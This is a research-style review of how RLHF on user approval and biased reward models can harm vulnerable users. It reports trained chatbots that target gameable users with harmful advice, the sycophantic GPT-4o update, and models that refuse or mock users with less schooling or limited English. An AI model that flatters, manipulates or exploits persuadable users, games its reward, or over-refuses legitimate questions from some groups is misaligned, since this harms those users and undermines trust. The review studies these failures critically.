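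In one of their examples, a 23-year-old aspiring fashion model asks whether to start smoking to stay thin, and a trained 8-billion-parameter Llama model replies, "I think you'd be a fool not to try". When a new parent says a friend suggested smoking for stress and asks for healthier options, the Llama model suggests some.

For each model, Eshuijs and colleagues measured how much more harmful its replies were to gameable users than to other users. In therapy-talk, this gap tended to be smaller in larger models, with a rank correlation of −0.84 between model size and the gap (−1 would mean that the gap shrank with every increase in size). In the other two settings, the gap tended to be larger in larger models, with correlations of +0.81 and +0.72.

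They trace the reversal to features of the settings, including the chatbot's role and whether it has to infer the user's traits. In therapy-talk, the chatbot has a caring role and the notes state those traits explicitly. In the other two settings, a general-purpose chatbot has to infer them from the user's wording. One plausible reading is that larger models are better at both avoiding obvious harms and detecting subtle cues, which would explain why size helps in therapy-talk but hurts in the other two settings.

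The training method also matters. The earlier experiment selected the ten best and ten worst of 160 conversations, each with a different prompt, so one rare harmful reply with a high rating could enter the training data. With GRPO, which compared five replies to the same prompt, a harmful strategy becomes more common only if the policy already produces it fairly often. In therapy-talk, many of the highest-rated replies to gameable users were safe, because a better tone or more personal wording also raised the rating. But this protection can fail. One 4-billion-parameter model resisted harmful strategies for the first half of training, then became more harmful than two smaller models from the same family.

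Most safety benchmarks did not predict which models would do targeted harm after training. In action-advice, models that scored as less sycophantic before training did less targeted harm afterwards, but in therapy-talk the sycophancy score had no significant relation to the outcome.

The replication makes it unlikely that the original finding was specific to KTO or to one model, but the main doubt remains because language models still supplied the approval.

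### Training on real users' reactions

Meta has trained a chatbot on real users' approval. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) built a reward model that predicts whether a Meta AI user will react to an answer with a heart, which happens for only about 0.1% of answers. They used this reward alongside separate ones for helpfulness and safety, and tested three versions of the chatbot on users, with at least a million prompts per version.

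A small weight on hearts raised their frequency by 9.7%, and a larger weight raised it by 28%. The scores for helpfulness and safety fell, and the chatbot's tone became more bubbly. With too much optimisation, it began ending messages with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!". The reward model also gave low scores to some justified refusals, since people rarely send a heart to a chatbot that has refused them. Filtering the training data barely helped, so Han and colleagues relied on the safety reward to compensate. The girl recovering from anorexia needs a chatbot to withhold calorie targets, so she would depend on the safety reward being strong enough.

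The gains in hearts are averages over users, so they don't show whether the chatbot learned to treat persuadable people differently. The experiment shows that real reactions, though sparse, contain enough information to change a model's behaviour, and that some of the change is unwanted.

Unlike comparisons, hearts and thumbs also teach a reward model how high the scores for a prompt should be overall. To predict whether a single answer will get a heart, the model has to learn which users and conversations tend to produce hearts, as well as which answers do.

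*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of improving chat models in a live product, describes this problem. The ratio of positive to negative reactions varied widely between kinds of conversation, such as romantic role-play and image generation, so a reward model could score well by recognising the kind of conversation. Reward models also gave too much weight to how satisfied the user had sounded earlier in the conversation. Both effects act much like a constant added to the score of every reply to a prompt, so they matter most when developers compare scores across prompts.

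Users also often skipped the thumbs-up when the model asked a clarifying question and gave it to the concrete answer that came later, so the reward model favoured long answers over questions. For the woman with the credit card debt, a question about her interest rate or savings might be the safest first reply. Users tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where pleasantries are common, and this encouraged flattery. The team stopped using such reward models as a direct training target and kept them as one of several scores for choosing among candidate answers.

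### What users of Claude approve of

Sharma and colleagues provide the best evidence on whether real users approve of answers that may harm them. From one week of Claude.ai traffic in December 2025, they estimate that about one conversation in 300 involves a severely vulnerable user, meaning something like a person in acute crisis or facing an immediate threat to their safety. At 100 million conversations a day, which they consider a conservative figure for a large chatbot, that would be about 300,000 such conversations daily.

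The researchers looked for conversations that could leave users with false beliefs, or in which users handed moral judgements or personal decisions to the model. Severe forms were rare, and the most common, a severe risk of false beliefs, occurred in 0.076% of conversations. Moderate and severe forms were more frequent the more vulnerable the user was.

The above-baseline approval of such conversations comes from a separate set of more than 500,000 user-rated interactions. In that set, approval was also above the baseline when the transcript showed that a user had actually adopted a false belief. It was well below the baseline when the transcript showed that a user had acted or judged against their own values, because users often expressed regret in these transcripts. Ratings can therefore penalise harm that users notice in time, but users may mistake a false belief for an insight.

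These figures don't show that vulnerable users in particular reward harmful answers, since Sharma and colleagues compared kinds of conversation rather than kinds of user. Each rating also applied to a whole conversation, and we don't know how the same person would have rated a more careful reply.

### A reward model that did not follow users' approval

Sharma and colleagues tested whether a reward model learns users' preference for answers that weaken their judgement. Their result doesn't fit a simple account of how training could produce a harmful policy, in which users approve of such answers, the reward model learns this preference, and training amplifies it.

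The researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 write 3,600 conversations that invited a harmful reply, for example by asking the model to confirm a claim or decide something for the user. They kept the 360 most likely to elicit one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 32 replies to each, and Opus 4.5 judged whether each reply supported disempowerment, for instance by giving a moral verdict instead of helping users work out their own view. The researchers used best-of-N, with N up to 32, to see which replies a standard Anthropic reward model would select. Anthropic had trained this reward model, which was about the size of Sonnet 4.5, to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers.

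The share of disempowering replies did not change substantially as N grew. It should have risen if the reward model had simply reproduced the pattern in the thumbs data.

The thumbs ratings and the best-of-N results may differ for at least two reasons. First, the reward model was trained for honesty and harmlessness rather than to predict thumbs-up ratings, and those aims may have offset any tendency to favour replies that please the user. Second, the thumbs ratings come from different conversations, while best-of-N selects among replies to the same one. People who bring personal problems to a chatbot may rate more generously, which would raise approval in those conversations without favouring one reply over another. Sharma and colleagues found the same pattern in every subject area, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

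The flat result is only partly reassuring. One might have expected a reward model meant to promote honesty to reduce the share of such replies, and it didn't. As with the gaps that Shapira and colleagues measured, opposite preferences on different prompts could also cancel out in the average. The judge sometimes classified nearly identical replies differently, and the prompts were artificial. But the test shows that approval of harmful answers doesn't automatically become a reward for them. Whether it does depends largely on what else goes into the reward and how much weight each part has.

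### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI changed that balance in an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. It began releasing the update on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. By Sunday 27 April the company had concluded that the model was behaving badly, and that night it changed the system prompt (the model's standing instructions). On Monday it began withdrawing the update, which took about 24 hours.

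In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, which made the model overly supportive and disingenuous. In a longer post on 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it wrote that the model had not only flattered users but also validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

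The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI considered this signal often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data. In an early assessment, OpenAI said it believed that all these changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The thumbs reward therefore probably contributed to the problem, but it has not been shown to be the only cause.

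A mixed reward could go wrong for a minority of users before average behaviour changed. Suppose the main reward scores a frank answer 1 point higher than an agreeable one, while the thumbs reward scores the agreeable answer 2 points higher for most users and 5 points higher for persuadable ones. If the thumbs reward makes up 20% of the total, the frank answer leads by 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 for most users, but the agreeable answer leads by 1.0 − 0.8 = 0.2 for persuadable users. At 40%, the agreeable answer leads for everyone. These numbers are invented, and OpenAI has not published its weights.

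In April 2025 average behaviour did change, and OpenAI's checks still missed it. Its offline tests looked good, but none of the tests it used to decide whether to release a model measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. That trial relied partly on thumbs ratings, the same kind of signal that had gone into the reward, so it was poorly suited to showing that the signal was misleading.

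The episode is good evidence that a reward based on real users' approval can help make a widely used model more sycophantic, but weak evidence that it leads to targeting persuadable users, because OpenAI described a general change in behaviour. OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

### What OpenAI has changed for users in distress

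OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let behavioural problems block a release even when user trials look good. It also planned to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, which is closer to what matters but takes longer to measure. It did not promise to stop using thumbs ratings. OpenAI acknowledged that people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which had not been a main focus of its safety work.

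OpenAI has since relied more on clinicians' judgement of how to answer distressed users well. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes work with more than 170 clinicians, who wrote ideal answers, rated replies and advised on written guides to good and bad behaviour. The company estimated that after an update, GPT-5 gave 65% to 80% fewer replies that fell short of those guides in several areas of mental health. Clinicians who compared the models judged that GPT-5 gave 39% to 52% fewer undesirable replies than GPT-4o. They agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time, so even expert judgement is a somewhat noisy training target.

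As part of the same work, OpenAI added emotional reliance on the chatbot to its standard safety tests. In difficult conversations involving such reliance, automated graders found that 97% of the updated model's replies met the guidelines, up from 50%. A user who is becoming dependent on a chatbot may well give these replies fewer thumbs-up ratings, because the replies encourage contact with other people.

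In May 2026 OpenAI extended this to risks that build up over time. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) introduces "safety summaries", short notes about earlier signs of serious danger that the model can use in later conversations. In tests that spanned several conversations, safe replies by GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, improved by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm and 52% in cases of possible harm to others.

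A model can learn from OpenAI's summaries that a person may be at risk, as it could from the user notes in the experiment by Williams and colleagues. A policy trained on that person's approval could use this information to exploit them, while one trained on clinicians' standards could use it to protect them. OpenAI limits the summaries to serious safety concerns, keeps them for a limited time and does not use them for general personalisation.

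In May 2026, OpenAI also launched Trusted Contact, an optional feature that lets adults name someone for ChatGPT to alert if the user seems to need support. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) warns that someone already in crisis may find the feature hard to set up.

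## Evidence that some groups of users are served worse

Users with little schooling or limited English may get weaker answers than other people do to the same questions. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) calls such disparities quality-of-service harms, meaning that a model is less useful to some social groups than to others.

### The same questions from different users

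In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) looked for this harm by describing the user to the model before asking it a question. They used 817 questions from TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, and 1,000 science exam questions from SciQ. Every question was multiple choice, so a reply was right, wrong or a refusal to choose.

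Before the question they put a short biography. Dr Sharon Williams is a neuroscientist with a Harvard PhD. Jimmy comes from a small town in Texas and didn't get much schooling. Alexei lives in a Russian village, likes fishing and folk music, and writes in broken English. The table gives the percentage of questions that each model refused, by type of user:

| User | Claude 3 Opus | GPT-4 | Llama 3 8B |
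|---|---|---|---|
| No biography | 3.61 | 0.19 | 1.95 |
| US, high education | 3.32 | 0.05 | 1.16 |
| US, low education | 3.01 | 0.02 | 1.55 |
| Foreign, high education | 3.77 | 0.02 | 0.60 |
| Foreign, low education | 10.9 | 0.03 | 1.83 |

Claude refused foreign users with little schooling three times as often as users without a biography. Neither trait had this effect alone, and Claude refused less educated Americans slightly less often than it refused users without a biography.

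Accuracy fell too. In one experiment, the biographies differed only in education and country. Claude answered 95.6% of the science questions correctly with no biography, 94.8% when the biography described an educated Iranian, 91.7% for a less educated American and 69.3% for a less educated Iranian. These figures count refusals as missed answers, so refusals may explain part of the drop to 69.3%.

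Comparing scores with and without a biography can mislead. Llama 3's science score was 88.7% without a biography, 74.3% for the less educated American and 67.4% for the educated American. Any biography seems to have lowered the score, so the drop for the less educated American may not reflect a penalty for poor schooling. As with the profile cards that Harry and colleagues used, it is safer to compare one biography with another.

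Poole-Dayan and colleagues also read Claude's refusals and judged 43.74% of those to less educated users to be condescending, patronising or mocking, compared with less than 1% of those to educated users. When a user whose biography described a Russian villager asked which bombs release most of their energy as heat, Claude declined to discuss weapons and offered to talk about fishing. It answered "nuclear" when the question came without a biography.

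Some of the mocking replies may reflect confusion about roles more than contempt. When asked about egg-laying animals, Claude answered in a rural drawl that "My schoolin' mostly focused on more practical things". It reads as though Claude had taken the user's biography for a part to play, though the reply is still no use to the user. Such confusion can't explain every case, since in another published example Claude addresses Alexei by name, gives him the right answer and still imitates his English.

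The researchers acknowledge that their generated biographies are caricatures and that few people introduce themselves this way. They chose the design partly because chatbots with memory carry personal details into new conversations.

### What newer models do

Poole-Dayan and colleagues published the study in the AAAI conference proceedings in March 2026, but its results describe models that were current in 2024. Later researchers have changed both the test and the models, so it is hard to tell whether the gap has closed.

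*Who's Asking?* (2025) reports factual tests of three Claude models from the 3 and 3.5 generations, again with descriptions of the user. The models did worse for basic readers than for advanced ones, and the Sonnet models often gave basic readers wrong answers or pointed them to simpler material. In many cases the models were also less accurate for credulous users than for sceptical ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet varied much less between users than the older Claude 3 Sonnet did, which suggests some improvement, but all three models are now old.

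In a direct follow-up, *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) asked Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-VL 8B to complete sentence openings from Wikipedia about politics, religion, race and gender. Some prompts included a biography describing the user as a Black, White or Singaporean man who worked as a sales executive. Others had no biography, with the instruction written in African American English, Singaporean English or standard American English.

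Qwen never refused. Gemma sometimes failed to complete the sentences, and its failure rate seems to have depended mostly on whether the prompt included a biography. Without one, Gemma failed about 4% of the time when the instruction was in standard English and about 5% when it was in African American English. It failed most often for the user who stated that he was Black, at about 29%, and averaged about 19% for the White and Singaporean biographies. Haq and Saldías call the gap between 29% and 5% a "dialect jailbreak", on the theory that stated identities trigger safety filters and dialect does not, but Gemma failed no less often with African American English than with standard English when neither came with a biography. Nearly 98% of the failures were evasions such as asking for the full prompt, and only 38 were outright refusals.

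The recent evidence on limited English is broader. For *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) started from real requests that Chinese speakers had sent to chatbots, mostly for help with writing. A language model translated each request into English at set skill levels, from very poor to excellent, on five scales: content, organisation, vocabulary, grammar and mechanics (spelling and punctuation). They gave 5,000 of these prompts to 34 open-weight models. They had another model rate the answers from 1 to 5, and also gave it a clean translation of each request to show what the user wanted.

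Each step up on a scale was associated with an answer that scored 0.04 to 0.14 points higher. A tenfold increase in model size was associated with a gain of about 0.21 points, so moving from very poor to excellent on one scale could make as much difference as using a considerably larger model. The models rarely copied users' spelling mistakes, but they gave less organised answers to less organised requests, which is unhelpful for someone who wants a presentable letter.

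Part of this effect may arise because requests with thin content contain less information about what to write, which no reward model could fix, rather than because of unequal treatment. However, mechanics was one of the two scales that mattered most, and bad spelling seldom removes information. When Zhou and colleagues compared pairs of requests with similar meaning, better mechanics still went with better answers, while better grammar went with slightly worse ones. The ratings are also rough, with a correlation of 0.55 between the judge and human annotators.

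Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Individual and Combined Effects of English as a Second Language and Typos*, rewrote standard English prompts in eight second-language varieties and added typing errors. The two changes together usually lowered model performance more than either did alone, but the combined drop could be smaller or larger than the sum of the separate drops.

Counting refusals would miss most of this unequal treatment. *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (2026) describes an audit in which GPT-4 and a Llama model did not refuse users of any identity, but their tone varied with the user's identity. *I Am Not a Kiddo!* (2026) is about answers that become simpler once a user mentions a disability. These users have to ask again for the detail, hide their disability or accept the simpler answer, a burden the researchers call an "inclusion tax".

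### Whether RLHF is the cause

Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest two ways in which RLHF could have produced their results, but they tested neither.

Their first conjecture is that raters who know little about a topic reward answers that confirm what they already believe, so models would learn to give less accurate answers to less educated users. This would follow only if the raters who share a misconception were also the ones judging prompts like Alexei's. If raters reward the misconception whoever asks, the policy gets worse for Dr Williams too. Raters and prompts could be matched in this way when people rate answers to their own prompts, as in PRISM. This is much less likely when contractors rate answers to strangers' prompts, as they mostly did for InstructGPT.

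The other conjecture is that training may discourage a model from answering people whom it might misinform. In one refusal, Claude told a user that the terminology seemed "outside the scope of your life experiences". Such caution would be a ranking effect, because the same refusal would score better relative to a real answer when the user seemed uneducated. But this explanation fits the numbers poorly, because if little schooling were enough to favour refusal, Claude should have refused Jimmy more often too.

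Pretraining could also produce these effects, without any influence from raters. A model trained to continue text learns that expert prose seldom follows a folksy introduction in broken English, so it may respond in a similar style and with a similar level of expertise. That would explain the imitated accents and perhaps some of the wrong answers. It explains less well Claude's polite refusals to discuss ovulation or nuclear power, which seem more likely to come from safety training.

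Separating these explanations requires comparing the same model at successive stages of training. In *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, Ryan, Held and Yang (2024) assembled nine such models with 7 billion parameters, built on Llama 2 and Mistral. They tested dialect using transcripts of American, Indian and Nigerian English speakers playing a game in which one player gives hints and the other guesses a secret word. The model read each transcript up to just before the correct guess and had to name the word.

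Before any instruction training, Mistral guessed right about 8% of the time in all three dialects. Supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers) turned it into OpenChat and added 36.3 percentage points for American conversations, 27.9 for Nigerian ones and 20.3 for Indian ones. Across the models, the gap between dialects grew from about 1% to as much as 17.1%. The preference tuning that followed changed scores much less. It significantly raised one model's American score, but none of the changes was significant for Starling, the model built on OpenChat.

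This is only weak evidence that preference tuning contributed little to the gap between dialects. A model that guesses 8% of the words correctly has little room to do worse in one dialect than in another, so fine-tuning may have exposed a gap that pretraining had already created. The models also represent RLHF poorly. Three of the four preference-tuned models learned from GPT-4's judgements instead of people's. The fourth, Llama 2 Chat, did use human feedback, but Meta had not released the version from before that stage, so Ryan and colleagues could not measure what the feedback added.

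Their results on other languages are stronger evidence that example answers matter. Neither Tülu 2's developers nor Zephyr's were targeting speakers of those languages. Tülu 2 was meant to be an English model, but about 13% of its example data was in other languages, and its reading comprehension improved in most of the languages tested. Zephyr's example data was 99.9% English, and the model got worse at answering questions in six of nine languages.

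### Reward models and African American Language

Testing a reward model on its own avoids some of the difficulty of separating the effects of different training stages. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on African American Language (AAL), a variety of English with its own grammar and pronunciation that many Black people in the United States and Canada speak.

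"Rejected Dialects: Biases Against African American Language in Reward Models" tested 17 reward models on RewardBench, a standard test of whether a model gives the higher score to the answer labelled as better. The paper used published rules to rewrite the prompts and both answers in African American Language (AAL). All 17 models then picked the better answer less often, by 4 percentage points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. One prompt asked for the PIN of a partner's phone. In mainstream English, the reward model correctly preferred a refusal, but in AAL it preferred an answer that supplied a PIN.

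The researchers changed the answers as well as the prompts, so the drop should not be read as a reaction to the user. In some of their examples, only the answers changed. For the prompt "Where can I euthanize my sick dog?", which was identical in both versions, the reward model preferred a sympathetic answer when the answers were in mainstream English and a bare refusal when they were in AAL. The reward model misjudged the AAL text, which would affect an AAL speaker only if the policy wrote in AAL.

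Another experiment by Mire and colleagues comes closer to isolating the effect of the user's dialect. They kept the prompt fixed and compared a mainstream answer with its AAL version. The reward models tended to prefer the mainstream answer even when the prompt was in AAL. With Eurus-RM-7B, for example, the preference was 0.96 standard deviations for a mainstream prompt and 0.85 for an AAL prompt. So this reward model was biased against answers written in AAL, and the user's dialect changed that preference only slightly. Training a policy against it would push the policy towards mainstream English for everyone.

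Whether this harms AAL speakers depends on what they want, and the researchers call for work with them to find out. Some might welcome answers in their own dialect, while others might dislike a model imitating it.

The rewritten text may also exaggerate the bias, because rules can produce sentences that nobody would write. All 17 reward models gave lower scores to the AAL versions of the RewardBench texts. When people had written both versions, six models scored the mainstream version higher, nine scored the AAL version higher and two showed no clear difference. The human-written texts are unusual input for a reward model, because they came mostly from social media and had no prompt, but the different result is a good reason not to rely on the machine-made versions alone.

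### Whose choices a reward model predicts

Li, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally*, took the ratings in PRISM and turned them into pairs of answers. For a group of users $s$, the agreement rate is the share of pairs that the reward model ranks in the same order as the user did:

$$\alpha(s) = \frac{\text{pairs from group } s \text{ that the reward model orders as the user did}}{\text{all pairs from group } s}$$

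The agreement disparity is the largest gap between any two groups that differ on one characteristic:

$$\Delta_{\text{agreement}} = \max_{s_i \neq s_j} \big|\alpha(s_i) - \alpha(s_j)\big|$$

If a reward model agrees with native speakers on 66% of pairs and with beginners on 57%, and every other level of English falls in between, the disparity is 9 percentage points. A score offset can't affect this measure. These are the results for nine reward models of 2 to 27 billion parameters:

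| Characteristic | Disparity (percentage points) | Reward models with a significant difference (p < 0.05) |
|---|---|---|
| Education | 2.5 to 6.0 | 2 of 9 |
| English proficiency | 4.2 to 11.1 | 4 of 9 |
| Religion | 7.8 to 16.1 | 8 of 9 |

Taking the largest gap among several groups inflates the disparity when some groups are small, so the large disparities for religion may be overstated. If a reward model agreed with five groups at the same underlying rate of 65%, and each group supplied 100 pairs, chance alone would produce an average disparity of about 11 points. This is presumably why one reward model's education disparity of 5.7 points had a p-value of 0.77. The significance tests account for this inflation, but they may overstate significance if they treat many pairs from one person as independent.

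The evidence is fairly good for religion, mixed for English proficiency and weak for education. ArmoRM, the reward model that favoured distressed users in the study by Harry and colleagues, had a disparity of 8.4 points for English proficiency, but this was not statistically significant (p = 0.088). Li and colleagues suggest that education matters less because raters are spread more evenly across levels of schooling.

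A disparity in agreement rates doesn't show which group is served worse, or why. People in PRISM asked their own questions, so one group may have asked questions whose answers are harder to rank. A group whose members rate carelessly would have a low agreement rate even with an ideal reward model. Agreement also benefits users only when they choose well, so a reward model that agreed perfectly with gameable users would serve them badly.

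*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) used seven open reward models to score the possible replies to American opinion survey questions, converted the scores into percentages and compared these with the views of 60 demographic groups.

The reward models best matched people from the American South with less formal education, and people with incomes under $30,000 also ranked high. This doesn't fit the idea that reward models favour educated, prosperous raters.

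A reward model's resemblance to a group's opinions is not evidence that the group is served well. A reward model that gives every option about the same score will resemble any group whose members disagree among themselves, and matching a person's political views doesn't help them with credit card debt. The prompts in the main comparison did not reveal who was asking, so the results describe the reward models' general leanings, not how they respond to cues about the user.

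### Mean scores for physicists and economists

Song, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All*, object to tests that ask everyone the same question, because different groups ask different questions and rarely say which group they belong to. A test that only swaps "he" for "she" would miss a reward model that performs badly on the problems poor people ask about. The objection is fair, but their alternative creates a worse problem.

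Song and colleagues define a reward model as fair if its average score is about the same for each group's own prompts when the answers are equally good. They collected 2,000 titles and abstracts of scientific papers from each of eight fields, including physics, economics and computer science. Each prompt asked for an abstract based on a paper's title, and the answer was the abstract the scientists had written. All eight reward models they tested gave significantly different average scores to different fields, and they conclude that all eight are unfair.

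The conclusion doesn't follow, because the differences may only be score offsets. Suppose a reward model gives physics abstracts an average score of 2 and economics abstracts an average of 1. Subtracting 1 from every score on a physics prompt would make the model perfectly fair by this definition, but it wouldn't change the optimal policy.

Equal averages can also hide harm. Suppose the reward model gives good answers a score of 2 for both physicists and economists, but gives poor answers 0 for physicists and 4 for economists. The model passes the test, which covers only good answers, but best-of-N then selects poor answers for economists.

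Another difficulty is that the researchers' main summary figure depends on each reward model's arbitrary zero point. Because reward models use different scales, they divide the largest gap between fields by the average score over all fields. For example, a gap of 1 and an average of 1.5 give 67%. Adding 8.5 to every score cuts this to 10%, and subtracting 1.6 instead turns it into −1,000%, though neither shift changes anything of substance. The published figures run from 9.78% for ArmoRM to 262.89% for a Tülu reward model, with one at −111.52%. They can't support the claim that better reward models are also fairer.

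With 16,000 abstracts, even small differences are statistically significant, so significance is not much help here. The reported statistics imply that an abstract's field accounts for about 3% of the variation in ArmoRM's scores and about 18% for the reward model with the largest effect. Those differences may be real, but they don't necessarily show bias between groups of people. Fields have different conventions for abstracts, and a reward model that gives long answers higher scores would favour a field with long abstracts. The only basis for assuming that all the abstracts answer the prompt equally well is that experts wrote them.

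Physicists and economists are also poor stand-ins for vulnerable users, because they are highly educated, can usually tell when an abstract is bad, and seldom suffer lasting harm from one. And a title about finance doesn't show that the person asking works in finance. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026) reports a related problem with real conversation histories. Models' answers to high-stakes questions differed only slightly between social groups, and mainly because of what people had talked about, since the models were bad at inferring who the users were.

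Average scores matter when developers filter a mixed pool of answers, as Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's experiment showed. For ordinary training, the concern that Song and colleagues raise is a reason to check how well a reward model ranks several answers to each group's own questions.

### A bias that did not reach the policy

Even when a reward model consistently prefers some answers to a question over others, the policy trained against it may show no visible effect. Ryan and colleagues found an example in Starling, whose reward model and policy were both public. They collected 554 questions from Reddit, such as which country has the best flag, and had the reward model score answers naming each of 181 countries. On average, it ranked the United States above 99.4% of the other countries. For the countries included in a 2017 poll of Americans, its ranking had a correlation of 0.93 with the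 poll's.

The policy's ranking of countries correlated poorly with the reward model's and closely with those of other models built on Mistral, including the original base model. The researchers' explanation is that questions of this kind did not come up during preference tuning, so the reward model could not change the answers. If so, the way a reward model scores signs of dialect or poverty would matter most when the training prompts contain those signs, and might matter little otherwise.

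This leaves a gap in the evidence about vulnerable users. Differences in average score are easy to find but show little about how users are treated. Differences in ranking exist for some groups, with the firmest results for religion and for text in African American Language (AAL). Many finished models serve people with limited English worse, but no experiment has traced this back to a reward model. Demir and colleagues came closest to tracing an effect from the reward model through to the finished model, but they tested cues of race and gender, not limited English.

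## The catalogued open problems of RLHF that this case exposes

In 2023 Casper and colleagues listed 23 problems with RLHF, grouped by the step at which each one arises. They call 13 of them tractable, meaning that better methods within RLHF could deal with them. They call the other ten fundamental, meaning that improvements to RLHF may ease them but overcoming them would take a method other than RLHF. They describe the distinction as soft. The last column of the table, which is not from their catalogue, notes how each problem may affect vulnerable users, with a dash where there is no clear link.

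| Step | Problem | Label | Link to vulnerable users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback | Finding representative, careful raters | Tractable | Raters with little schooling are scarce |
| Feedback | Raters with harmful biases | Tractable | Raters may mark down a dialect |
| Feedback | Raters who poison the data | Tractable | – |
| Feedback | Careless mistakes | Tractable | Hurried raters may prefer a quick read |
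| Feedback | Raters who see only part of the picture | Tractable | Raters don't know the user's circumstances |
| Feedback | Tasks too hard for people to judge | Fundamental | Weak financial or medical advice can look sound |
| Feedback | Raters who fall for misleading answers | Fundamental | Gameable users approve of harmful answers |
| Feedback | Biased choice of examples | Tractable | Prompts from distressed users may be rare |
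| Feedback | Cost against quality | Fundamental | Long conversations are expensive to rate |
| Feedback | Rich against efficient feedback | Fundamental | Comparisons omit how badly an answer hurts |
| Reward model | One person's values resist a reward function | Fundamental | Preferences change with a person's state |
| Reward model | One function can't represent a diverse society | Fundamental | A majority can outvote a vulnerable minority |
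| Reward model | Misgeneralisation from correct labels | Fundamental | Warmth may pass for good advice |
| Reward model | Reward hacking | Fundamental | A policy can target a few users |
| Reward model | Evaluating reward models | Tractable | Averages hide small groups |
| Policy | Optimising it effectively | Tractable | Score offsets can make PPO noisier |
| Policy | Attacks by adversaries | Tractable | – |
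| Policy | Failure in deployment despite correct rewards | Fundamental | Real distress may differ from training prompts |
| Policy | Power-seeking | Fundamental | – |
| Policy | Biases from pretraining | Tractable | Broken English may get less expert answers |
| Policy | Loss of variety in answers | Tractable | – |
| Both together | Each changes the other's training data | Tractable | Repeated training can entrench a bad habit |
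| Both together | Efficiency against overfitting | Tractable | – |

Most entries have some link to vulnerable users, partly because the entries are so broad. The five reward-model problems are the most relevant because they concern what a score can express and how developers would notice a wrong score.

### One person's changing preferences

Even one person's preferences are hard to turn into a score, because they depend on context and change over time. The student who emails his professor in a panic may want reassurance that day and find it tiresome the next. A reward model can account for this only if his message shows how he feels. Otherwise the prompt is the same on both days, and the model gives each answer the same score.

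Some recorded preferences may not reflect anything the rater wants. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for cases in which one person had rated two very similar items on a 100-point scale. In the PRISM dataset, the two ratings differed by at least 15 points in 20% of these cases. One person rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

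They also used PluriHarms, in which people rate how harmful a prompt is. When prompts differed only in wording, 29% of the pairs of ratings were more than 15 points apart. One person gave the maximum harm rating to a request for help overriding a reactor's safety systems and zero to a rewording of it.

These inconsistencies may not average out. In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the raters gave harm ratings about 13 points lower than the other half. Part of that gap may be arithmetic, since a rater who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. When Ghafouri and colleagues left out highly inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. The changed verdicts do not show which raters were right, and the researchers acknowledge that it is still unknown whether such filtering improves a reward model.

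Consistent raters can also mean different things by "helpful". One may look for information, another for emotional support and a third for practical steps. Each would pass a consistency check, and their disagreement over a reply to a distressed user would look like a clash of values even though they had answered different questions. Clearer instructions might fix that, but ratings that reflect only how an answer feels at the time are harder to fix. Ghafouri and colleagues warn that a health assistant could learn to say what patients find comforting in the moment instead of what helps them over time.

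### One reward function for many people

Suppose answer A is worth +1 to 90% of users and −20 to the distressed 10%, while answer B is worth 0 to everyone. A might be a brisk repayment plan that most people find mildly useful and that someone close to breaking point finds crushing. Its average value is

$$0.9\times 1 + 0.1\times(-20) = -1.1$$

so B is better on average. Now let users choose between the two, each picking the answer that is better for them, with nothing in the prompt to show who is distressed. A wins 90% of the comparisons, and the Bradley-Terry model gives it a lead of

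$$\ln\frac{0.9}{0.1} = \ln 9 \approx 2.2$$

If the base policy gives both answers equally often, training at β = 1 raises A's share from 50% to 90%. The average value to users falls from −0.55 to −0.99, even though every user chose correctly and the reward model fitted the choices exactly. Training would still favour A if the choices were noisy. If each user followed the Bradley-Terry rule with their own values, A would win 66% of comparisons and its reward would be about 0.65 higher.

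The comparisons don't record how much A hurts distressed users. If A were worth −2 to them instead of −20, they would still choose B, and the data would be identical. But A would average +0.7 and be the better answer overall. A method that uses only these comparisons must therefore get one of the two cases wrong.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls the missing information hidden context. This is anything that influences the feedback but isn't an input to the reward model, such as the rater's identity, mood or instructions. In one of the paper's examples, a company trains a college-admissions chatbot on its customers' feedback. Most customers are well off and prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot learns to mention the grant less, which slightly improves the service for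 most users and badly hurts those who need it.

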